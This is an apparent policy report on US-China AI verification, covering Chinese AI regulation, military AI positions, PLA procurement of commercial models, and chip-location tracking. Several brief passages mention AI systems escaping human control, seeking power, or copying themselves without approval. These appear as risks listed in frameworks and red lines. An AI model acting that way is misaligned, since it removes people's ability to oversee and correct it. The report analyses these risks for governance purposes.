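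Suppose China fell two years behind because it lost access to foreign chips and to American models it could learn from. Disclosure would mostly help the United States, which would learn whether its restrictions were working. China would confirm its weakness and could do little with what it learned in return. A high cap would help China, since only American companies would be near it. Washington would have little reason to bargain for limits on a rival so far behind. If it feared its own systems, it could slow down alone, and ChinaTalk argues that this would endanger the American lead less than many people think, partly because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy.

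With China close behind, as it is now, both governments could gain from disclosure. Washington would want to know that China had no large hidden stock of chips, and Beijing would want to know that American companies weren't training much stronger models in private. A cap at the level of today's best American models would favor China, which could catch up in about seven months at its past pace, or later if it had fewer new models to learn from. Freezing each country's total number of chips would instead favor the United States, which would keep an advantage of roughly seven to one.

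Both countries might also gain from avoiding a race in which neither has time to test its models. Anthropic agrees that a close race would be destabilising, but it wants the United States to prevent one by widening its lead. As in the previous case, a wider lead would give Washington less reason to bargain.

If China moved ahead, the two sides would probably swap arguments. American officials would worry about revealing weaknesses, and Chinese companies would have methods worth stealing and less reason to give their models away. A cap on AI would then mainly restrain China. By the weaker-side argument, Beijing could disclose more with less risk once it was ahead, but it has published no warhead total even as its nuclear arsenal has grown. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best work, China could also be ahead for some time before anyone outside knew. The chip forecasts make a general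 Chinese lead unlikely this decade, though China could lead in particular fields, as it does in robots.

### Would China reject a freeze?

According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on AI. A stronger claim is that a state in this position will refuse any freeze, because a freeze would make its second place permanent.

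Whether a freeze would benefit China depends on what its leaders expect to happen without one. Suppose they think they have a 30% chance of catching up and a 70% chance of falling 14 months behind. They should then expect to be 9.8 months behind on average, so a freeze at today's seven-month gap would be an improvement. They should refuse only if they put the chance of catching up above 50%, or if catching up matters much more to them than falling further behind. On Epoch AI's chip forecasts, a pessimist would accept the freeze. But Beijing has told Chinese companies to hold off buying one of Nvidia's best chips to protect domestic suppliers, which suggests some confidence in catching up.

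The claim also assumes that every limit would freeze the present gap. A common ceiling would let China catch up, so a China confident of doing so might accept such a limit while rejecting a freeze.

When China signed the nuclear test ban, it accepted a freeze while it was behind. But a country can have enough warheads to deter an attack even if its rival has more. Nobody has proposed a comparable threshold for AI, which makes it harder for the country in second place to stop. The leader has the same difficulty. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, none had a clear answer.

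## How open is China about civilian AI safety, and how guarded about military AI?

Chinese AI companies must report a good deal about their chatbots to their government, and Chinese institutions publish long documents about AI risks. But China looks more open than it is, because the most detailed reports go only to Chinese regulators. On military AI, China publishes principles but very little about its systems.

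### What companies tell the regulator

Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must test the model and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. This rule dates from August 2023, and a technical standard issued in 2024 sets out the tests. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and must get acceptable answers to 90%. It must also list at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of a sample of them.

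The CAC publishes the names of the services it approves, but not their test results. Foreign governments might learn less from those results than they hope. A model could pass after giving 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, so a pass is weak evidence against rare but catastrophic failures. Many of the 31 risks the tests cover are political, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites research finding that the government has increasingly written political requirements into its technical standards for generative AI.

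The filing rule applies only to services for the public. A company can train a powerful model for research or its own use without filing it, so even the Chinese government wouldn't learn about every large training run from the filings alone.

China keeps adding reporting duties. Since 15 July 2026, platforms with more than 100,000 monthly users that host chatbots with invented personalities have had to give their local regulator a security assessment, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stopped letting users create such chatbots before the deadline.

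Many Chinese experts feel that their country already has a fairly complete system of AI regulation, while the United States lacks even a basic federal one. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some of them ask why Washington keeps presenting itself as the leader on AI safety. They have a point about domestic oversight, but reports made under that oversight don't help foreign governments that never see them.

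### What foreigners can see

The main public document is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, published the first edition in September 2024. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* lists risks that range from biased answers to AI systems that escape human control and compete with people for power. The second edition, published a year later, added five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The committee published a third edition in September 2026.

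The Carnegie Endowment notes that the framework isn't binding but considers it a useful preview of future Chinese standards. Foreigners can learn from it what Chinese officials worry about, so it provides transparency about intentions, but they can't learn whether a particular company has dealt with any of the risks.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed safety commitments that included testing their models for dangerous behaviour and being more open about their safety measures. Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, saw "a surprising consensus" with American companies. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes him but is more sceptical, arguing that the Communist Party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so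 promising to make AI safe can also mean promising to censor it.

The commitments are voluntary, and the record of compliance is mixed. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, also joined an international pledge in Seoul in May 2024 to publish its plans for handling severe risks by February 2025, but it missed the deadline. Chinese companies have since taken some visible steps. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported in autumn 2026 that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance had set up a safety department, and Moonshot had restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks.

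Published tests are better evidence because they can embarrass the developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In the same period, CAICT acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape human control, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk was unlikely to materialize soon. Companies register for the institute's latest round of tests, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a company that expects a bad result can presumably stay away. If it has published its model's weights, however, anyone can test the model.

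Concordia AI runs a public service that monitors the risks of leading models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A government intent on hiding all bad news about AI would have suppressed these findings.

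| Disclosure | Who receives it | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Test results before a chatbot's launch | Chinese regulator | Yes |
| Names of approved services | Everyone | The regulator publishes them |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Everyone | It is only guidance |
| Company safety commitments | Everyone | No |
| Independent tests and research papers | Everyone | No |
| Published model weights | Everyone | No |

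Almost everything Chinese companies disclose to foreigners is voluntary. China's regulators could release some of the reports they require from companies. A smaller step would be to agree with other countries on how to test models. In March 2026, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, suggested exploring mutual recognition of test results while chairing the first meeting of a new standards group on AI safety. The group's vice-chairs come from a research institute of the police ministry, two state cybersecurity bodies and CAICT, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Mutual recognition would require each country to explain its tests well enough for the other to trust them, but not to reveal where or how a company trained its model.

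### Joint work by scientists

Chinese scientists have gone further than their government in writing about verification. Since October 2023, a group including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao of China and Yoshua Bengio of Canada has met in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" for AI. For example, systems should not help people build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve themselves without human approval.

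In Venice that September, the group called for research into ways for states to check one another's claims about AI safety. In Shanghai in July 2025, it asked governments to agree on verifiable red lines. The signatories spoke only for themselves, and most are academics or former executives with no authority over China's data centres or armed forces. But some advise officials, and the statements show that well-known Chinese scientists can support verification in public.

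Chinese researchers also publish technical work on AI safety. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 papers a month on the risks of the most advanced models. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international assessment for governments. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says China's leading developers are becoming more willing to discuss governance publicly, citing recent remarks by DeepSeek's chief executive and a co-founder of Z.ai.

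Foreign officials can discuss AI safety with the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment calls it China's "self-described" counterpart to foreign bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the association held the Shanghai AI conference's first plenary session on safety that July, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

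### The world AI organisation in Shanghai

At the same conference, China proposed an international organisation for AI but gave few details. A year later, on 16 July 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that 29 countries had signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan.

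Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. The organisation is supposed to help members find AI products and services, train people, coordinate technical standards and share good practice. It is also meant to reduce AI risks, but the functions he lists don't include inspection or any duty to report on AI systems. The agreement creates a council of member states and a secretariat, but no inspectorate. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI.

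The voting rules would let a small group run the organisation. The council needs two-thirds of its members present, and if they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With all 29 founders as members, 20 could meet and 14 of them could carry a decision. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so at first two countries could outvote the third. Magliveras thinks the organisation's future will be in doubt if membership doesn't grow well beyond the minimum.

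He also thinks its promoters are mainly interested in Asia and Africa, and perhaps Latin America, rather than Western states. That would make it a good place for China to influence technical standards, but not to negotiate limits with the United States. The council could in principle adopt binding rules later, but Article 3 would still keep the armed forces outside its remit.

### China's papers on military AI

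China presented its position paper on military AI in December 2021, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The Chinese government urged states to be prudent, keep weapons under human control and avoid seeking absolute military superiority through AI. It asked major powers in particular to restrain themselves, but proposed no declarations or inspections that would let others check whether they had.

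In July 2022 China gave a group of government experts under the same treaty a more specific paper on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without further human action. It proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. A weapon in the unacceptable group has five features:

- It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its mission.
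- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the ban would cover almost no weapons. But having any one of them can't be enough, because the first feature would then ban every lethal autonomous weapon. The examples below show how the test works when all five are required.

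| Weapon | Lethal | No human control | Unstoppable | Indiscriminate | Learns beyond expectations | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary landmine, once laid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Drone that seeks out radars and can't be recalled | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Learning drones that choose human targets but have an off switch | Yes | Mostly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Learning robot that kills anyone it meets and has no off switch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

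No sensible army would want the weapon in the last row, since it might kill the army's own soldiers. A developer could also take it out of the banned group by adding an off switch.

China's rule for acceptable weapons could be stricter than its ban. It would require these weapons to stay under human control, comply with the laws of war and allow people to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, that would exclude a drone designed to complete its attack after the enemy has jammed its radio link, and the ability to do this is one of the main military reasons for building autonomous drones. The radar-seeking drone in the table would also fail to qualify as acceptable, but it isn't unacceptable under China's definition either. China didn't explain what rules should apply to weapons that fall between the two categories.

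Both categories would be very hard to verify. An inspector could confirm that a drone carries explosives, but whether an operator can stop it depends on its software, which its owner can change after the inspection.

China still favors a narrow definition of autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that when the expert group met in 2025, China, Russia, Israel and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in its description of these weapons. Most other states wanted to remove the word, partly because keeping it might exempt weapons that only wound people or destroy equipment. In September 2025, 42 states, including none of these four, said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft text.

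The 2022 paper also leaves out AI that helps commanders choose targets but doesn't fire at them. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, note that since 2023 diplomats have paid more attention to such systems and to reports of their use in Gaza and Ukraine. A commander who approves each target after a few seconds' thought has formally kept control, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons wouldn't cover the software that proposed the targets.

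### Summits and UN votes

Since 2023 the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have hosted summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the first summit's general call to action but declined to endorse the more detailed Seoul blueprint of 2024, which called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China probably didn't object to that principle, because Xi Jinping agreed to it with President Biden two months later. None of the summit documents is binding or provides for verification, so fear of inspection doesn't explain the refusal.

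| Decision | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| First UN resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, committee vote, November 2023 | Abstained | Voted in favour |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Didn't endorse | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Abstained | Voted against |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Didn't endorse | Didn't endorse |

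The nuclear resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), warned of the risks of building AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. Russia, Britain and France joined the United States in voting against it, while India and Pakistan abstained with China. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The resolution also declares that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. China often says much the same, so it has less reason than the other nuclear powers to object to that passage.

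China has mostly taken a middle position, supporting general principles but avoiding more detailed texts. The United States has shifted much more, from supporting most of these initiatives to opposing or ignoring them. In November 2025 it also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which a UN committee approved by 166 votes to 5, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States stayed away from the UN's first meeting on the subject, held in Geneva in June 2026, and that Russia rejected any binding measures.

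### Military AI in the 2025 white paper

The AI part of China's 2025 white paper on arms control, at the end of chapter IV, is about military uses. The State Council Information Office writes that people must keep ultimate responsibility and that weapons must remain under human control. It promises that China won't join an AI arms race, but also says that China is building up its "military intelligence", meaning AI for the armed forces, and preparing for worst cases. It calls for a broad international framework, and for ethics training, quality checks and plans for responding to risks.

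The passage doesn't mention verification, inspection or transparency. Yet elsewhere in the same white paper, the government calls for verification of the biological weapons ban and devotes a paragraph to China's "transparency and openness" in space. The omission could reflect how early the discussion is, since there is no treaty on military AI to verify. But China has put off verification in a new field before. Its 2008 draft treaty with Russia to ban weapons in space, revised in 2014, left verification for a possible later agreement.

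In the white paper, the government also opposes "sci-tech barriers" and the overextension of national security, its usual terms for American export controls. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that critics fear Beijing will use talks on AI mainly to complain about those controls. The white paper's language gives that fear some support. Mokry reads the white paper as a whole as a sign that China will try to shape the rules in new fields while keeping its military capabilities strictly secret.

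### Is the contrast specifically Chinese?

American companies are also more open about civilian AI than the Pentagon is about military AI. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long safety reports on their new models, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans. American companies tell the public more about their tests than most Chinese companies do, but they are less likely to publish their models. The US armed forces, like China's, keep the performance and weaknesses of their AI systems secret.

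The difference is larger in military policy. The Pentagon first published its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The 2023 revision required senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before use. It didn't ban any type of weapon, so China's position is stricter on paper. But anyone could read who had to approve a weapon and what requirements it had to meet. China has published no comparable rule for its own forces.

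The Pentagon also names many of its AI programmes, and their costs, in its public budget requests. Outsiders even know that software called the Maven Smart System helped American forces find targets in Iran in early 2026. Some of this became public through war, and China's forces have fought no recent war that would reveal their systems. China displays drones at parades, but the public learns little about how autonomous they are.

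Publishing a rule on who approves autonomous weapons wouldn't help an enemy find or defeat them, and it would fit China's stated preference for openness about intentions. The argument that a weaker side needs secrecy therefore doesn't explain why China hasn't published one. The habits of a secretive military bureaucracy are a more likely reason, as they were for the missile headquarters missing from Chinese maps.

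### Could civilian openness spread?

Civilian and military AI can both fail in unfamiliar conditions, and engineers can test them with similar methods. Chinese and foreign experts who learn to compare tests of chatbots might later discuss how to test a targeting system, or agree to warn each other after a serious accident. They could do much of this by sharing methods, without revealing details of any weapon.

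China's civilian rules give its armed forces no reason to open up. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) supervises companies and what their chatbots tell the public, while the armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The reports that companies file help the government control them, but weren't designed to reassure foreigners. Requiring similar reports from the armed forces wouldn't reassure foreigners unless they could see the results.

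Space is a discouraging precedent. China registers its satellites with the UN and lets the public visit launch sites. But in January 2007 it destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, scattering thousands of pieces of debris, and took almost two weeks to confirm the test. Years of growing openness about civilian space flight haven't led China to publish comparable information about its anti-satellite weapons.

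The chemical weapons treaty is more encouraging. China accepted routine visits to its factories and, in principle, searches of military sites in the same agreement, rather than opening its factories first and its bases later. If that is a guide, other governments would have to include military AI in an agreement from the start, but WAICO's founders have already left it out of theirs.

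## Could inspectors separate civilian from military AI in China?

An agreement that leaves out the armed forces, as WAICO's does, depends on governments being able to tell which AI is military. This is hard in China, where the government has tried for decades to bring civilian and military industry closer together. The armed forces now buy AI from universities and young private companies as well as from arms makers.

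### Military-civil fusion

*Military-civil fusion* is China's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian bodies and the armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present name in 2007. The emphasis has shifted under Xi Jinping, who wants private companies to compete for military contracts and the armed forces to draw on all of China's technology.

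In 2017 the Communist Party created a commission, chaired by Xi, to direct the policy of military-civil fusion. The industry ministry supervises the "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities that work closely with the armed forces. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of radars and other military electronics, has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. Officials now use the word "fusion" less often in public, though McFaul and colleagues think the goals are the same.

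Observers disagree about how far practice matches the policy. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* treats fusion as effective, and says fusion made military use of DeepSeek's models only "a matter of time". But anyone can download those models, so the armed forces could have used them without the policy. McFaul and colleagues find that efforts to open up military buying have had mixed success, and that state companies still face little competition for major weapons. They can't tell whether the policy brought in new suppliers or whether China has more technology companies than it used to.

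### Who sells AI to the armed forces

McFaul and colleagues wrote their study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It covers 2,857 notices in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, announced the winner of an AI-related contract between January 2023 and December 2024. An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning*, examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts.

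The researchers searched for Chinese terms such as "swarm" and "target recognition", had a language model check each notice, and settled disagreements by hand. Their broad definition of AI includes drones, virtual-reality training and data processing. They counted 1,560 contract winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two.

| Type of supplier | Contracts | Share of contracts | Published value | Share of value |
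|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 764 | 48% | $100.8 million | 26% |
| State-owned companies | about 410 | 26% | $242.9 million | 63% |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | 26% | $43.4 million | 11% |

The count for state-owned companies is an estimate based on the average value of their contracts, which was almost $750,000. Private companies won the most contracts, but these were mostly small, with an average value of $170,000.

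"Private" here means only that a company doesn't report state ownership, and many of these companies almost certainly have informal ties to the state. For example, a former senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute founded Sichuan Tengden, and two regional governments invested in it. The company sold a combat drone to the PLA's missile force, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon system.

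The Seven Sons and the Chinese Academy of Sciences won almost half of the contracts that went to research institutions, but universities without a special military role won many too. Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University, which an Australian think tank had rated a low risk for military ties, won five.

The study can't show how the PLA spends most of its AI money. It leaves out classified contracts, and the unclassified ones with a published price total $535.5 million over two years, well under 1% of Chinese military spending. State arms makers may have a much larger share of the classified work. Even so, inspectors who visited only well-known arms makers would miss a good deal of China's military AI.

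### Military use of commercial models

More recent records name particular models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee published a joint report on Chinese AI. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the military purchasing records in that report. In a notice of 10 July, the military asked for DeepSeek at a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In January it had sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. As early as October 2024 it had sought models from Zhipu, now Z.ai, for an office network.

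The committees also reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. From this they inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit had a line of contact, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. The notices are firmer evidence, though they show what the military wanted to buy, not what it has used in an operation. The report also has a classified annex, which outsiders can't assess.

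The Jamestown Foundation reports that private companies have won most of the PLA's contracts for tools that use DeepSeek. Other PLA requests cover ship tracking, drone swarms and deepfakes, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

The House Homeland Security Committee also finds that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. American businesses therefore run some of the same model families that the PLA wants for its cyber range. An inspector who found one of these models on a computer would learn almost nothing about whether the work was military.

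American models have military uses in China too. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which describe distilling American models into local ones. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, couldn't use an outside model for classified work, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run entirely inside military networks. An inspector at OpenAI's data centre would have seen a customer asking for help with code.

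### Vaynman and Volpe's two scales

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is more severe for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), explain the difference with two scales. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much inspectors need to see. *Integration* is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might learn.

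Long-range rockets show why it matters whether military and civilian technology can be told apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. Washington wanted inspections to tell them apart, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The two governments then agreed on limits without inspections.

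Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors inside the plant learn little about the rest of a country's forces, and most states have accepted inspections. By contrast, navies and merchants use ships for almost everything, but a battleship is easy to recognise, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without inspectors.

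Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", in which inspectors need to see a lot and governments can't risk showing it. They put cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953 in this zone. Of these, only biotechnology has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it.

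The chemical industry is among the most widespread, but chemical weapons have only a narrow military role. That helps explain why China could open its chemical plants to inspectors. AI has many military uses, so those inspections are a weaker precedent for it.

The table places AI on both scales, with nuclear technology for comparison. The first four rows concern distinguishability and the last two integration.

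| Attribute | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | Same plants for reactor fuel and bomb fuel | Same chips and data centres |
| Development | Same until the final weapon stage | Often the same until training on military data |
| Deployment | Weapons programmes can imitate civilian ones | Alike in data centres, easier to tell apart in some weapons |
| Speed of conversion | Faster as stocks of material grow | Sometimes days |
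| Range of uses | Few | Many industries and military tasks |
| Cost of one more unit | High | Almost nothing for a copied model |

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". They are predicting by analogy, because AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied. The dead zone contains only five cases, and they list no attempt at an agreement for one of them, motor vehicles. Their argument is most convincing for finished AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in the code, and less convincing for very large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.

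### A data centre with three tenants

A hypothetical Chinese data centre has 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. A university rents 2,000 for climate research, a company uses 7,000 to train and run a chatbot, and a military contractor rents the other 1,000. The contractor downloads an open-weight model that recognises objects in photographs and trains it further on pictures of warships, using 40 chips for five days.

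| What inspectors want to know | Could they find out? |
|---|---|
| How many chips the site has | Yes, by counting them |
| How much electricity it uses | Yes, about 13 megawatts at full load |
| Whether a very large training run is under way | Probably, because thousands of chips would work together for weeks |
| Who is using the chips | Only in part |
| What the work is for | Rarely, without reading the data and code |
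| Where a finished model goes | No |

The warship project needs only 200 of the 1 million chip-days the site provides over 100 days, or 0.02%. If inspectors could account for 99% of the site's work, the unexplained 1% would be enough for 50 such projects. At the chip speed in the earlier examples, the extra training takes about 7 × 10²¹ operations, below even the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require approval.

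A list of tenants would help, but a tenant may be working for another organisation. McFaul and colleagues found 439 organisations with at least two PLA contracts, then reduced the number to 338 by tracing subsidiaries to their parent companies. Inspectors with a few days on site would struggle to trace tenants this way. The university might also have a PLA contract and use its own 2,000 chips for it.

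American export policy faces the same difficulty. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, says the PLA gained access to American technology through DeepSeek. He wants rules on Nvidia's H200 chips that would keep military users from gaining such access again. To enforce those rules, Washington would have to know who uses the chips after they are sold.

Even if inspectors knew the customer for an AI system, they might not recognise its purpose. Beijing Jiaotong University won a PLA contract to develop a "Deep Reinforcement Learning Uncertainty Analysis Module", a title that would equally suit research on driverless cars. Training data can be more revealing, since thousands of labelled pictures of American destroyers have few civilian uses. But the PLA would be very unlikely to let foreigners see which ships it was teaching a model to recognise, and a chatbot company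 would object to inspectors reading its data to check for military material.

Inspectors also couldn't track a model's weights after training. A contractor could load its model into a drone a thousand kilometres away, or a company could give its chatbot to a military command centre months after an inspection had correctly found only civilian work.

### A ban on military uses or a cap on compute

To enforce a ban on a military use, such as AI that selects targets without human approval, inspectors would need to know what the work is for, which would be the hardest thing to establish at the shared data centre. They could get the facts needed to enforce a cap on compute that applies regardless of purpose. All 10,000 chips would count, whoever rented them. As in the earlier example, they would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors would have time to notice.

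In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, such a cap would remove most of the need to tell military from civilian AI, but would leave the risk of exposing other secrets. AI would then be closer to warships than to cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities. Under a ban on cyberattacks against hospitals, for example, other governments could look for the effects of an attack without inspecting anyone's software. They acknowledge that governments could then respond only after the damage is done.

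A cap on compute would also restrict civilian developers, such as a company training a model to design medicines. It wouldn't stop the warship project or most other small military models. It would mainly limit the most powerful general models, which armed forces might want for planning, intelligence and cyberattacks.

The cap would have to include military data centres. If it exempted them, China could move a large training run to an army base, or declare a commercial site military, and close ties between companies and the PLA would make that easier. But inspecting military sites would again risk exposing other secrets. Managed access could reduce that risk, for instance by letting inspectors count chips and measure power without seeing what the chips are used for. China accepted managed access to military sites in the chemical weapons treaty, but has never had to grant it.

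### The Pentagon buys commercial AI too

Chinese negotiators could point out that the United States has the same problem. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System comes from Palantir, a commercial software company. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a contract worth up to $9 billion to supply the armed forces with cloud computing. A Chinese inspector at one of these companies' data centres would have as much trouble working out who was using the chips, and for what, as an American inspector would in China.

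They would be largely right, because most of the difficulty comes from the technology rather than Chinese policy. Still, a Chinese company's assurance that it does no military work is less reliable than an American company's. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, while American companies can more easily refuse the government and challenge it in court. The PLA may rarely need to compel anyone, since 3,789 organisations appear as bidders in the notices that McFaul and colleagues studied.

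Those notices also don't quite fit China's reputation for secrecy. The PLA published them itself, and foreign researchers used them to identify hundreds of its suppliers. But the PLA published them voluntarily and could stop, as China did with its plutonium reports.

Because both countries have this problem, neither is likely to accept inspections that examine what its AI work is for. Washington would hardly let Chinese inspectors read the data behind Maven, so it can't expect Beijing to let American inspectors read the PLA's data.

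## How has China reacted to chip tracking and compute controls?

Inspectors may be able to find out where a chip is even if they can't tell what it is computing. The United States is preparing to require location checks on the AI chips it exports, and the same technique could help verify an AI limit. But China has encountered chip tracking only as part of American export controls. Its government has responded by questioning whether American chips are safe and by steering Chinese companies towards domestic ones.

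### What a timed reply shows

A chip that answers a server's message within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,000 km away, because light in optical fibre cannot travel farther than that and back in that time. The chip is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays.

That is precise enough for many export checks. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland China, because even Hainan, the southernmost province, is almost 2,000 km away. A slow response proves much less, because the chip might be in China or in Malaysia on a bad connection.

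Verifying an AI limit would take more precision, because inspectors would want to check whether a chip was in the data centre China had declared. Knowing only that a chip was within 1,000 km of Beijing would leave an area of about 3 million square kilometres. To place it within 10 km, a server would have to receive the chip's reply within a tenth of a millisecond, which is possible only if the server is nearby. China would therefore have to host trusted servers near its data centres, much as it hosts monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban.

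*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could also combine the delays from several servers with records of past traffic to estimate a chip's most likely position. But estimates based on normal traffic are easier to fool than limits based on the speed of light. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an owner with fast private cables can make a chip seem to be somewhere else, and so can anyone who takes over one of the servers. The method also misses chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip has to be running and connected to respond, and it doesn't show who is using a chip.

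*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences rather than by a secret key, which an owner could leave behind in a decoy after moving the real chip. In a test on 24 of Nvidia's H200 chips, the paper's program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from one run, and every time when it could use the better of two. But each run took 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made the program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of about 2,900 km.

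### The summons of July 2025

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. In July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed using location checks to keep such chips out of "countries of concern".

On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security had already posted a warning about foreign hardware with "backdoors", hidden features that would let a manufacturer collect data from a device or control it remotely. The ministry suggested that people in sensitive posts could use Chinese chips and operating systems, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

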